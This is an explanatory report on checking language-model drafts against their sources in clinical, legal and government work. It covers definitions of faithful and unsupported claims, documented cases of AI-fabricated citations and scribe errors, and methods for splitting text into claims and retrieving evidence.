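# Fact-checking and faithfulness evaluation of language model text in high-stakes professions

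## What it means for a text to be supported by its source

Faithfulness evaluation means checking a text against the material it reports. It has become a technical field because language models, the programs behind assistants like ChatGPT, now draft text that professionals act on, such as notes of medical consultations, summaries of judgments and briefings on case files. Invented sentences in these drafts read as smoothly as accurate ones, so readers can't identify them by style. A person or another program has to compare the draft with its source.

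The *source* is the material that a text is meant to report, such as a transcript, a patient record, a judgment or the documents returned by a search. A *claim* is a single statement in the text that can be checked against the source. A claim is *supported*, or *faithful*, if it appears in the source or follows from it. Otherwise it is *unsupported*, and it is also *contradicted* if the source contains something incompatible with it. A text is faithful if all its claims are. An *omission* is something that the source establishes and the reader needs, but that the text leaves out. A claim is *factual* if it is true of the world, whether or not the source supports it.

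A text can be faithful to its source without being factually correct, and vice versa. If a referral letter gives the wrong dose of a drug and a summary repeats that dose, the summary is faithful but false. A faithful text is also limited by what its source contains. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a phone assistant that answers questions from nurse-midwives in Zanzibar using 87 guideline documents. Its answers were specific when the guidelines contained the right passage and vague otherwise.

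The opposite case is a text that is true but unfaithful to its source. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address, which is correct but contradicts the passage. A more ordinary example comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, in which Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. One article covered the race for London mayor without giving the year, and a model's summary correctly added "2016".

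Shing, Shivade and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* that faithfulness matters far more than factuality in clinical summaries, because unsupported new information makes the output less transparent even when it is true. The reader can't tell a correct addition from an incorrect one without checking outside the source. Maynez and colleagues (2020) found that over 90% of the material their models added from outside the article was wrong. Those models were far weaker than today's, and the error rate may well have fallen, but readers will have the same difficulty unless every addition is correct.

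### A telephone call and its note

In this invented case, a patient phones a doctor about chest tightness that began yesterday. The doctor asks about allergies, but the answer is inaudible on the recording. The doctor promises to arrange an ECG (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and tells the patient to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to the arm. An *AI scribe*, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, then writes three lines.

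| Drafted note | What the call contains | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Chest tightness since yesterday" | The patient reports exactly this | Supported |
| "Allergic to aspirin" | A question about allergies and an inaudible answer | Unsupported |
| "ECG performed today" | A promise to arrange an ECG | Contradicted |
| (no line) | Advice to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to the arm | Omission |

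The aspirin line may be true, since the patient may have mentioned aspirin without the microphone picking it up. It is still unsupported, because nothing on the recording confirms it. The ECG line is different because the recording contradicts it.

Studies of AI scribes have found errors like these. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a 16-week trial of a scribe in Australian outpatient clinics. Of the 43 staff who answered the survey, 47% had seen invented or incorrect content, including drug allergies and investigations that nobody had discussed, although 88% rated the quality of the notes favourably. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of scribes, lists records of examinations that never took place among the known failures. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*,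 a study of simulated medication histories, gives an example of a plain contradiction, in which the software entered a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known".

Two people rely on the invented note. The *signer* is the doctor who took the call, reads and approves the draft, and is responsible for the text. The *reader without the source* is a hospital doctor who later treats the patient and has only the note. The signer can remember that no ECG was done. The hospital doctor may look for the tracing or assume that a colleague has already read it, and may withhold aspirin, a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack. The hospital doctor also cannot know what the patient heard about calling an ambulance.

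The distinction between the signer and a reader without the source is less clear than it looks, because people remember consultations imperfectly. One medical officer in the Australian trial came across an unfamiliar passage in a draft and could not verify it from memory, telling Memon and colleagues, "I don't know whether it actually happened or not happened."

### Why models fill the gaps

A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible clinical note has an allergy entry. Clinicians very rarely write there that the answer was lost. So where the source has a gap, the most likely continuation is often the kind of content that usually appears in that place.

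In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 the notes from 100 emergency visits. They asked it to summarize each visit without adding anything that was not in the note. The hospital's research database had blanked out parts of the notes to protect patients' privacy, and reviewers found 15 errors in which the model had filled in a blank. This was the most common kind of invention in the study. One summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine. Most of the errors in the study had little potential for harm, but this one scored 6 on a scale from 0 to 7.

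Revised instructions have not always stopped models from adding information missing from the source. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system in several Taiwanese hospitals whose model sometimes supplied an average body temperature that was not in the record. The developers tightened the prompt and required a nurse's review, but they judged the remaining risk unacceptable and stopped using the model for vital signs.

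A model can add unsupported material partly because it learned to do so from its training examples. In the BBC data, journalists wrote the target summaries, and Maynez and colleagues found that 76.9% of them contained material the article did not support. A journalist might, for example, add the year of an election from memory.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain errors more generally, through two stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text. They prove that a well-fitted model will generate errors even if that text contains none, and that its error rate will be roughly at least twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid statements with invalid ones. The worst case is arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training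 text appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The second stage should teach the model to hold back when it is uncertain, but most of the tests developers use to judge models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Their proofs mainly concern facts recalled from training. Applying them to information missing from a transcript is an extension, but a natural one, because a stranger's allergy is as arbitrary as a stranger's birthday.

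### Contradicting the source and adding to it

The aspirin line and the ECG line fail in different ways. A distinction that Maynez and colleagues drew in 2020 still shapes how researchers talk about the difference. An error is *intrinsic* if the model misused the source's own material, and *extrinsic* if it brought in material from elsewhere. The article on the London race mentioned the office of mayor and named Sadiq Khan as a candidate. One system combined the two into "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", an intrinsic error. Another renamed Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith", an extrinsic error because "Nigel" was not in the article.

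The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have since changed. Liu and colleagues describe a later usage in which intrinsic errors directly contradict the source and extrinsic errors are statements the source cannot verify. This differs slightly from the original meaning, since nothing in the article denied that Khan had once been mayor. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. The aspirin line is therefore extrinsic under the original definition and the one Liu and colleagues describe, but under Kalai and colleagues' definition only if the patient can in fact take aspirin. Given these differences, "contradicted" and "unsupported" are safer terms.

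The distinction matters in practice because a checker has to search differently for each fault. The checker can expose the contradicted claim by finding one passage, the promise to arrange an ECG. Showing that the aspirin line is unsupported means going through the whole call and finding nothing that supports it.

"Hallucination", the popular term for all these failures, is defined even more loosely. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) traces it to psychiatry, where it means vivid perception without a stimulus, and reports the objection that a model misperceives nothing and instead produces text without regard to truth. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) audited recent papers and found that only 35% defined the word as confident incorrectness, the paper's preferred meaning. Williams and colleagues use it only for invented content whose correct value is absent from the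 source, and classify contradictions as "inaccuracy". By their definition, the aspirin line is a hallucination but the ECG line is not. Memon and colleagues apply the word to anything incorrect, misleading or fabricated. Readers therefore need to know which definition a study used before they can interpret its hallucination rate.

### Where inference ends

Everyone accepts a paraphrase as faithful, but there is disagreement over whether to accept what a sensible reader would add. Maynez and colleagues took the permissive view that additions are acceptable if they are true given the document and background knowledge, and noted that the field had reached no consensus. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, use a definition that accepts a statement if the source states it, logically entails it or "heavily" implies it. The last criterion can admit a good deal that the source neither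 states nor entails.

The most careful attempt to map the disputed ground is by Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. Write D for the source, E for outside knowledge of the world and s for a sentence in the summary, and let D ⊨ s mean that s must be true if D is. Knowledge of the language itself counts as part of D. Then:

- s is supported if D ⊨ s;
- s is contradicting if D ⊨ not-s;
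- s is "out-dependent" if D alone does not entail it but D and E together do;
- s is fabricated if none of these holds.

An example of the third class, out-dependent sentences, comes from golf. An article records that Jack Nicklaus collected a sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary credits him with six wins at the Masters. Anyone who follows golf knows that these are the same thing, but that connection isn't in the article. Of 2,044 sentences, most of them from model-written summaries of news and similar passages, about 74% were supported, 15% were contradicting or fabricated, and 9% were out-dependent. Counting the out-dependent sentences as errors would raise the error rate from about 15% to about 24%.

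Conversation makes the problem worse, because speakers leave out what they both know. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) uses the term *circumstantial inference* for details in a summary that are inferred from circumstantial evidence in a dialogue but that nobody stated. Nobody in the invented call mentions a heart attack, yet the ambulance advice makes little sense unless the doctor had one in mind. It is unclear whether "possible cardiac cause" would be a faithful line in a summary, because it is a fair reading of the call but attributes to the doctor a diagnosis the doctor did not state.

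Medical researchers draw the line in different places, even on overlapping data. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, and Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, both tested models on notes from the same collection of synthetic consultations. Faisal wants a note strictly grounded in the dialogue and treats plausible additions as a risk to patients. Fatehi and colleagues, who work at the health-services company Optum, regard some unsupported lines as ordinary documentation convention and leave them out of their main accuracy score. One such kind is the pertinent negative, a recorded absence such as "no shortness of breath". (A line whose severity their system rates as critical still blocks the note, whatever its kind.)

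Writing "no shortness of breath" when nobody asked about it does little harm if the person signing the note was on the call. But a hospital doctor would assume that somebody asked, and might rule out a diagnosis because of it. From here on, a claim is therefore "supported" only if the source states or entails it. A claim that also needs outside knowledge is unsupported, however reasonable, so this rule sometimes flags harmless claims.

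### Whether leaving something out is unfaithful

Researchers also disagree about whether to count omissions as hallucinations. *Beyond human ears* notes that some studies of scribes do, while others count only factual inaccuracies, which is one reason published rates vary so much. Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, treats faithfulness and completeness as separate and essential requirements. Williams and colleagues also counted omissions separately and found that 10% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inaccuracy, 42% a hallucination and 47% an omission. Only a third were free of all three.

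Separate tallies seem right, partly because faithfulness alone is too easy to achieve. Shing and colleagues point out that anything copied from the source is faithful by definition, so the first three sentences of a patient's record would count as a perfectly faithful summary of a month in hospital.

The other reason is that the two judgements depend on different things. A reviewer can check whether the call supports "ECG performed today" from the call alone, but deciding whether the ambulance advice belongs in the note also depends on who will read the note and what for. Two reviewers might therefore agree on every word of the call and still disagree about including the advice. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, similarly treats transcription as a matter of fidelity to what people said, and deciding what a record can safely leave out as a matter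 of judgement.

This report therefore treats omission as a separate fault from unfaithfulness, even though an omission can make the supported lines around it misleading. If the signer deleted the aspirin line and corrected the ECG line, the note would be entirely faithful, but the hospital doctor still would not know about the ambulance advice.

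## How unsupported statements have reached courts, hospitals and governments

Errors like those in the invented telephone note have appeared in appeals, medical letters and reports to government. The court cases are the best documented, because judges publish their decisions and opposing lawyers have a reason to look for mistakes.

### From invented cases to invented witnesses

The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in a New York federal court. Roberto Mata was suing an airline over a knee injury, and his lawyers filed a brief that relied on several court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT for helpful precedents without giving it a source to work from, and it produced text that looked like law reports. The airline's lawyers looked for the decisions and couldn't find them. Mata's lawyer had checked a case by asking ChatGPT whether it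 was real, and had accepted its answer that it was. The judge fined Mata's two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

In *State v. Sandoval*, a murder appeal in New Mexico, ChatGPT had source material to work from. A jury had convicted Oscar Sandoval of murdering the mother of his children, and he was serving a life sentence. Stephen Aarons, a Santa Fe defence lawyer, took on the appeal in 2025. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary" of the trial. He then prepared a brief with ChatGPT and filed it without verifying it.

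Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the court's order. The brief included four witnesses who did not exist, two of them supposedly police officers. It also attributed false testimony to three other named people. According to the brief, Danny Stanton had received threats from the defendant, Linda Stanton had described the threats to her husband, and Mariah Chavez had described the shooter's clothing and appearance. The brief also misrepresented two earlier decisions of the New Mexico Supreme Court, where it was filed.

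The order lists the Stantons separately from the fabricated witnesses, and NetForLawyers' *New Mexico Attorney Disciplined for Improper ‘Supervision’ of Generative AI Output* describes at least one victim of false attribution as a real witness from the trial. Cole (2026), in *Lawyer Cites ChatGPT-Invented Fake Witnesses in Murder Appeal*, however, counts the Stantons among the invented people. False words attributed to a real witness were harder to find than a nonexistent police officer, because finding them meant reading what the witness had said rather than checking a list of the trial's witnesses.

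Aarons was in the best position to check because he had the transcript, but he told the justices, "I didn't check the transcript against the summary of proceedings," as Olaque (2026) reported in *New Mexico Supreme Court finds attorney in contempt of court*. The court discovered the false testimony, according to NetForLawyers, and in August 2026 it ordered Aarons to explain. He had practised for more than 40 years and had recently taken courses on the use of AI.

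On 9 September the court held Aarons in direct contempt and ordered him to pay $5,000, the same sum as in *Mata*. It also referred him to the state's disciplinary board and barred him from appearing before it until any disciplinary proceedings were over. The court struck out all the briefs filed in the appeal, so a public defender had to start again while Aarons's client, Sandoval, remained in prison. At the August hearing Aarons admitted that he had not told Sandoval directly about any of this.

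### What the count of court cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher who teaches in Paris, keeps the most widely used record of such cases, the AI Hallucination Cases database. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

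The database generally includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on false material generated by AI, although Charlotin also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It therefore omits errors that nobody noticed or that lawyers corrected before a judge commented. Its coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. It counts decisions rather than errors, and a single decision can involve many errors. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* concerns one lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations.

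The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it doesn't include how many filings people prepared with AI or how many of those contained errors. For the same reason, it can't show who makes the most mistakes. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers, taken from the database in October 2025. About 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or firms of up to 25 lawyers. Pfefferkorn concludes that the typical offender is a small practice using ChatGPT, but notes that small practices also dominate the American profession. Large firms may also have staff who catch errors before filing.

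The same download contained 160 cases involving people who represented themselves. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). He provisionally categorises 64% of its entries under people without lawyers and 18% under lawyers and their firms. He warns that these figures do not establish how the groups' error rates compare, and that some entries are only suspected cases.

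The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives quarterly figures for 2026 of 462, 435 and 376, followed by 117 in the fourth quarter up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. The fall may be real, but the recent figures are probably incomplete. Together with the 712 cases known in late December 2025, the 2026 figures add up to 2,102, which is 232 short of the November total. Most likely, Charlotin keeps finding older decisions, in which case the latest quarters will grow too.

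Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". That is reasonable given a few thousand decisions worldwide, but those decisions cover only the errors that somebody caught.

### Consultations and the letters that follow

Medicine has no equivalent of the published judgment, so its errors come to light mostly through complaints. In August 2026 Healthwatch England, the official body that represents patients, warned about AI scribes in the National Health Service. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes four of its examples:

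- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning that there was no sign of a particular kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told that they had the condition.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
- A summary recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue taking Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.
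- A summary omitted a consultant's instruction to seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication.

The clinician could have corrected each of these errors before approving the text. Healthwatch found that patients were often the ones who noticed, and warned that errors may stay in the record if patients miss them. The examples show that a small error can change the meaning of a record, as when dropping one short word made a reassuring result frightening. They can't show how often scribes fail, and audits report widely varying rates.

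The health service in England was using 27 different scribes. The medicines regulator had not classified them as medical devices, so hospitals could use them without the safety tests that such devices must pass.

Rebecca Green, an Australian patient, agreed to let a urologist's AI system document their first appointment. After surgery for kidney stones in March 2026, she read a letter from the urologist to her family doctor that said she was microdosing psychedelic mushrooms. She had never taken them. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports that the letter also offered the mushrooms as a possible explanation for earlier bleeding around her kidney. A doctor who accepted that explanation might have stopped looking for the real cause.

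Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury at the time and feared that a record of illegal drug use would damage her case. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. The claim appeared to have come from dictation or transcription, but the urologist could not establish exactly how it got in.

### Reports and statements from public bodies

The best-known government case involves Deloitte Australia, which in 2025 reviewed the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The federal employment department commissioned the review under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited a book by a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford. Crawford had written no such book, and its subject was outside her field. Rudge found about 20 errors in all, including a made-up quotation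 from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported that Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

That defence may be correct, since a recommendation can be sound even if one of its footnotes is false. But officials reading the first version could not have known which of its findings rested on real evidence. Deloitte and the department could both have looked up the references before publication, but neither caught the errors.

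More recent cases involve public officials directly. In 2026 a senior lawyer for the Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian as understanding that the reference came from an AI-generated answer to an internet search. Two judges called the lawyer's explanation "unsatisfactory". People searching online may not recognise that an AI-generated answer needs the same checking as a brief drafted by a chatbot.

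Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that a police officer investigating a serious assault uploaded a genuine transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked it to write a victim personal statement, the document in which people tell a court how a crime has affected them. The officer asked for the highest sentence and a text that would make a judge weep. Such a prompt could lead the model to depart from the transcript, because the mother's actual words may not have been the most moving ones possible.

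The Court of Appeal dismissed the offender's attempt to challenge a four-year sentence, but said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. The officer was taken off frontline duties. The case was one of at least 25 from 2026 that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found by searching published judgments from England and Wales for undisclosed AI use and related problems.

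### How often models add to a source they have

To measure how common these errors are, evaluators have to collect a large sample of a model's output and check all of it, including the text nobody complained about. Vectara, a company whose software answers questions from its customers' documents, publishes a leaderboard based on this kind of check. Each model is told to summarise the same set of documents, using only what each one contains. A classifier developed by Vectara then scores how well each document supports its summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below a threshold.

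On 22 October 2026 the leaderboard reportedly showed that an automatic classifier had judged between 6.5% and 19.2% of the newest models' summaries to contain something unsupported. Even the lower figure is about one summary in 15, although the models were given the documents to summarize. The classifier's mistakes affect these rates. Vectara also sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, so it stands to gain if customers worry about them, but it applies the same test to every developer's models.

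In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated a tool used at Mount Sinai, a group of seven hospitals in New York, to summarise patients' notes. Epic, a supplier of electronic patient records, builds the tool into its software. *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), a summary of the study by the health technology company Yesil Science, reports the results. The researchers had 706 of the tool's summaries and used 30 to develop an automatic detector, which split each summary into small factual units. On five more, the detector agreed with physicians about 96.95% of 295 units. On the remaining 671, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinated.

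This figure is close to Vectara's but means that errors were much more frequent, because it is a share of units rather than of summaries. The detector flagged about seven of the roughly 60 units in the average summary. If the flagged units were spread fairly evenly, almost every summary would count as hallucinated on a leaderboard like Vectara's.

The detector disagreed with the physicians on nine of the 295 units, or about 3%. If it was wrong equally often in the full set, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 15%, and five summaries are a small sample for even that estimate. Yesil Science overstates the result by describing nearly one in eight facts as fabricated, since a detector's flag is not proof of fabrication. But the rate is high enough to make it worrying that 45.9% of the clinicians surveyed felt comfortable relying on the tool's output with little verification.

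### Invented authorities and misreported contents

An invented authority, such as a nonexistent judgment or book, is the easiest of these errors to expose because anyone can look it up, as Avianca's lawyers and Rudge did. In court, someone usually also has a financial reason to check. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers often find the false cases, and that an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered theirs.

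Of the 50 entries in Charlotin's database dated between 9 and 23 January 2026, 47 involved invented case law. In 21 of those 47, the court filing also misquoted or misrepresented something real. Only three entries rested entirely on other faults, such as false quotations from real judgments. Models may invent cases far more often than they misreport them, but the difference may also reflect how easily each fault is detected. A search can expose an invented case in a minute, whereas someone has to read a real judgment to discover that a brief has misdescribed it. In some of the 21 filings with both faults, the invented citation may have prompted someone to read the rest closely.

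A fall in the number of recorded cases is therefore hard to interpret. A drafting tool that looks up every citation could eliminate citations to invented cases and still misreport real cases, as legal research tools sometimes do. Charlotin's count would fall, but the remaining errors would be harder to find.

Judgments are public, so anyone can check what they contain, but a consultation, a police interview or a patient's file is usually open only to a few people. The New Mexico court could expose the false testimony because it had the trial record, and Green could expose the false claim of drug use because it was about her own life. Her family doctor had only the urologist's letter, and no search would have shown that it was wrong.

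## Splitting a text into claims and finding the passages that bear on them

Most systems that check a text against its source first break the text into short claims. For each claim, they search the source for relevant passages, then judge whether those passages support the claim. Researchers call this approach "decompose-then-verify".

A whole sentence is a poor unit for checking because part of it can be right and part wrong. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a hospital summary written by a language model: "Due to worsening septic shock, the patient required vasopressors and was intubated." The patient did need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but according to the nurses' notes, doctors had intubated the patient for a procedure. A checker that gives the sentence a single verdict will either miss the error or reject the whole sentence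 without showing what is wrong with it. Clinicians who checked model-written summaries for the study also agreed with one another less often on whole sentences (84.7%) than on shorter claims (88.5%).

The best-known early method is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to check model-written biographies against Wikipedia. It splits a text into "atomic" claims, short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and calculates the share that the source supports:

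FActScore = supported atomic claims ÷ all atomic claims

A biography with 40 atomic claims, 30 of them supported, scores 75%. But Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics* that two systems that divide the same text into different numbers of claims will give it different scores.

### From sentences to claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a more careful method developed at Microsoft Research. Claimify uses a language model to process the text one sentence at a time, with the neighbouring sentences as context.

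The model first selects the checkable content, dropping sentences that contain only opinion or advice and trimming mixed sentences to their factual part. Next it resolves pronouns and other unclear references. A checker can't verify "They will update the policy next year" without knowing who "they" are, which policy the sentence means and which year it was written in. Finally, the model splits the clarified sentence into claims. It puts any context it has inferred in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so that the checker knows those words were not in the original sentence.

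If the context doesn't settle what a sentence means, Claimify labels it as ambiguous and extracts nothing from it. This avoids checking a claim that the writer never made. But if the sentence is in a clinical note, the hospital doctor will still have to interpret it. A system for professional use should probably pass such sentences to a person instead of skipping them.

Clinical notes also contain many instructions and questions, which are neither true nor false. The instruction "call an ambulance if the pain spreads" can be checked once it is rewritten as "the doctor told the patient to call an ambulance if the pain spreads", which a recording can support. Chung and colleagues found that 19.8% of the sentences in summaries written by clinicians could not be checked as written, mostly because they were incomplete or vague. When a language model rewrote the same summaries as claims, the figure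 fell to 0.4%.

Rewriting a text as separate claims can leave out details that need checking. Metropolitansky and Larson tested four extraction methods on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, using a language model to grade the results. About 99% of the claims extracted by one method, Claimify, followed from the original text, but they covered only 87.6% of the checkable details. Another method, VeriScore, was just as accurate but covered only 56.1%. A checker could therefore report that every claim is supported without having examined a good part of the text.

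A splitter can also correct a mistake that the checker was supposed to find. Huang imagines a splitter turning a false statement about a man called Lanny Flaherty into a claim that gives his correct date of birth. The claim passes, so the text gets credit for something it didn't say. In the invented telephone note, a splitter would do the same by rewriting "ECG performed today" as "ECG to be arranged". Huang proposes checking that the original text implies each claim, that the claims together imply the original text, and that no claim repeats another.

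### Splitting the ECG line

Suppose the scribe had combined two lines of its note into "ECG performed today for chest tightness". There are several ways to split this line:

| Split | Claims | Supported by the call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | "An ECG was performed today for chest tightness" | 0 of 1 |
| Moderate | "The patient had chest tightness"; "An ECG was performed today because of the chest tightness" | 1 of 2 |
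| Too fine | "The patient had chest tightness"; "An ECG was performed"; "The ECG was today" | 1 of 3 |

The moderate split is the most useful because it isolates the error and keeps the link between the ECG and the symptom that prompted it. In the finest split, no claim includes the reason for the ECG.

Losing the reason for the ECG makes no difference for this call, because nobody performed one. But suppose the source were a hospital record showing that the patient had a routine ECG in the morning, before a planned operation, and that the chest tightness began that afternoon. The record would support all three small claims, yet the line would be false. A doctor reading it would think that somebody had already investigated the tightness.

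Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be broken down as far as "California exists". Claims like this always pass fact-checking, so they raise a text's score without making it more reliable.

### When missing context changes the verdict

How much context a claim needs is partly subjective, so Metropolitansky and Larson looked for a test that doesn't rely on a reader's opinion. One of their examples is a sentence about John Smith arguing for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. A splitter might extract "John Smith supports government regulations". This claim reads well on its own, but a checker might find evidence that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare and reject the claim, although the original sentence was correct.

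One test for missing context has a language model rewrite each extracted claim with as much context as possible. The system then searches the web separately for evidence on the original and the rewritten claim, and judges both. Missing context counts as a problem if the two versions get different verdicts.

With Google Search, the verdicts on the short and full versions differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 11.9% to 13.0% of those from the three other methods. The figures with Bing were about a percentage point higher. For another 7% to 8% of Claimify's claims, both versions were judged to be supported, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. For example, a splitter might reduce a sentence calling Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies to "Miller has been described as an architect", and a search might then confirm it with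 a page about a Miller who designs buildings.

Claimify's advantage over the other methods is therefore small, and with every method, the verdict on about one claim in eight changes when the context the splitter left out is restored. Some of those changes may be noise, since two web searches can return different pages for reasons unrelated to context. Two people are less likely to be confused in a patient's record, but the record may contain a dozen ECGs, so the date of an ECG and the reason for it are as important to include in a claim as a name.

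### How finely to split

The best size of claim depends partly on the checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) repeatedly merged pairs of human-written atomic claims from the FActScore data until some claims contained 16 pieces of information. They gave claims of each size to three small language models and measured each model's confidence, meaning the gap between the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false". When the models could look up evidence, one was most confident with a single piece of information per claim, another with two, and the third with four.

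They then trained a program to keep splitting claims for as long as this made the checker more confident. On claims from the search engine Perplexity, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points. On claims from ChatGPT, accuracy barely improved overall, and in one setting it was 65%, compared with 81% to 89% for other ways of splitting. Confidence had risen there too, so a checker's confidence is not a reliable guide to how finely to split claims.

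The same program did badly in a later comparison by Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*. They trained a splitter to identify the relations in a sentence, such as cause, time and negation, before dividing it, so that the claims would preserve them. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported texts that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it flags, so guessing scores 50%.

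| Splitting method | Average claims per text | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FActScore | 22.9 | 64.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.4% |

Splitting too little was especially harmful with long answers from Copilot. The program from Lu and colleagues left these answers almost whole, and the checker then flagged only 8% of the unsupported ones. With the splitter from Magomere and colleagues, the checker flagged 50% of the unsupported answers but also about 39% of the supported ones, so it did not do much better than guessing.

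Other researchers keep the small pieces but attach the context to them. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) represents a claim as a core statement with a subject, a relation and an object, and adds labelled qualifiers for details such as time or cause. The ECG line would become something like (patient, had, ECG), with the qualifiers "time: today" and "reason: chest tightness". The system counts the core and each qualifier separately, so for the routine ECG before an operation, it could accept the test and the date but mark the reason as wrong.

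Liu and colleagues tested this on 157 biographies already checked by hand. TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by about 8 percentage points on average, a modest improvement on VeriScore, which keeps the qualifiers inside the sentence and differed by about 9. In a separate test on short claims that came with their evidence, checking each claim whole worked best. With one model, this scored 87.6 on F1, a measure out of 100 that falls with both missed errors and false alarms, while TriQua scored 83.5. Splitting made the checker too strict, because it rejected a whole claim if a single piece was doubtful.

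Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, instead return to the full claim at the end. Their system divides a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and looks for a passage that supports each part. On its own, this step lowered one model's accuracy on FEVER, a standard set of short factual claims, from 88.7% to 61.1%. The system then gives the model the passages it has found and asks whether they support or contradict the claim as a whole, which raised accuracy to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset in which splitting had reduced accuracy, this last step recovered 53.2% of the loss. It can't fully prevent what Dey and Collomosse call patchwork, in which each part of a claim finds support in a different document but no single event matches the whole.

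These results conflict less than they seem to. Checking a claim whole worked best when the claim was short and its evidence was attached, but failed on answers of many sentences. For a clinical note, it would be sensible to check each sentence whole and also check its parts to locate any error. Most of these experiments used small models, and stronger ones may be less sensitive to the size of the claim.

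### Searching a long source

To check each claim, a checker can read the whole transcript of a phone call, but a patient's record may run to thousands of pages. Most systems therefore divide the record into short passages, called chunks, and retrieve only those that seem relevant to the claim.

Two common ways to find passages are word-based search and embedding search. A word-based search looks for passages that share words with the claim, so it is good at finding drug names and other rare terms. It would miss a passage in which a patient describes chest tightness as "a belt round my ribs". An embedding search can find that passage because it compares meanings. A model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. This search is less precise, because two drugs that doctors use for the same purpose can have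 almost identical embeddings. Many systems therefore run both searches and pass the combined results to a reranker, a slower model that reads the claim and each passage together and ranks the passages by relevance.

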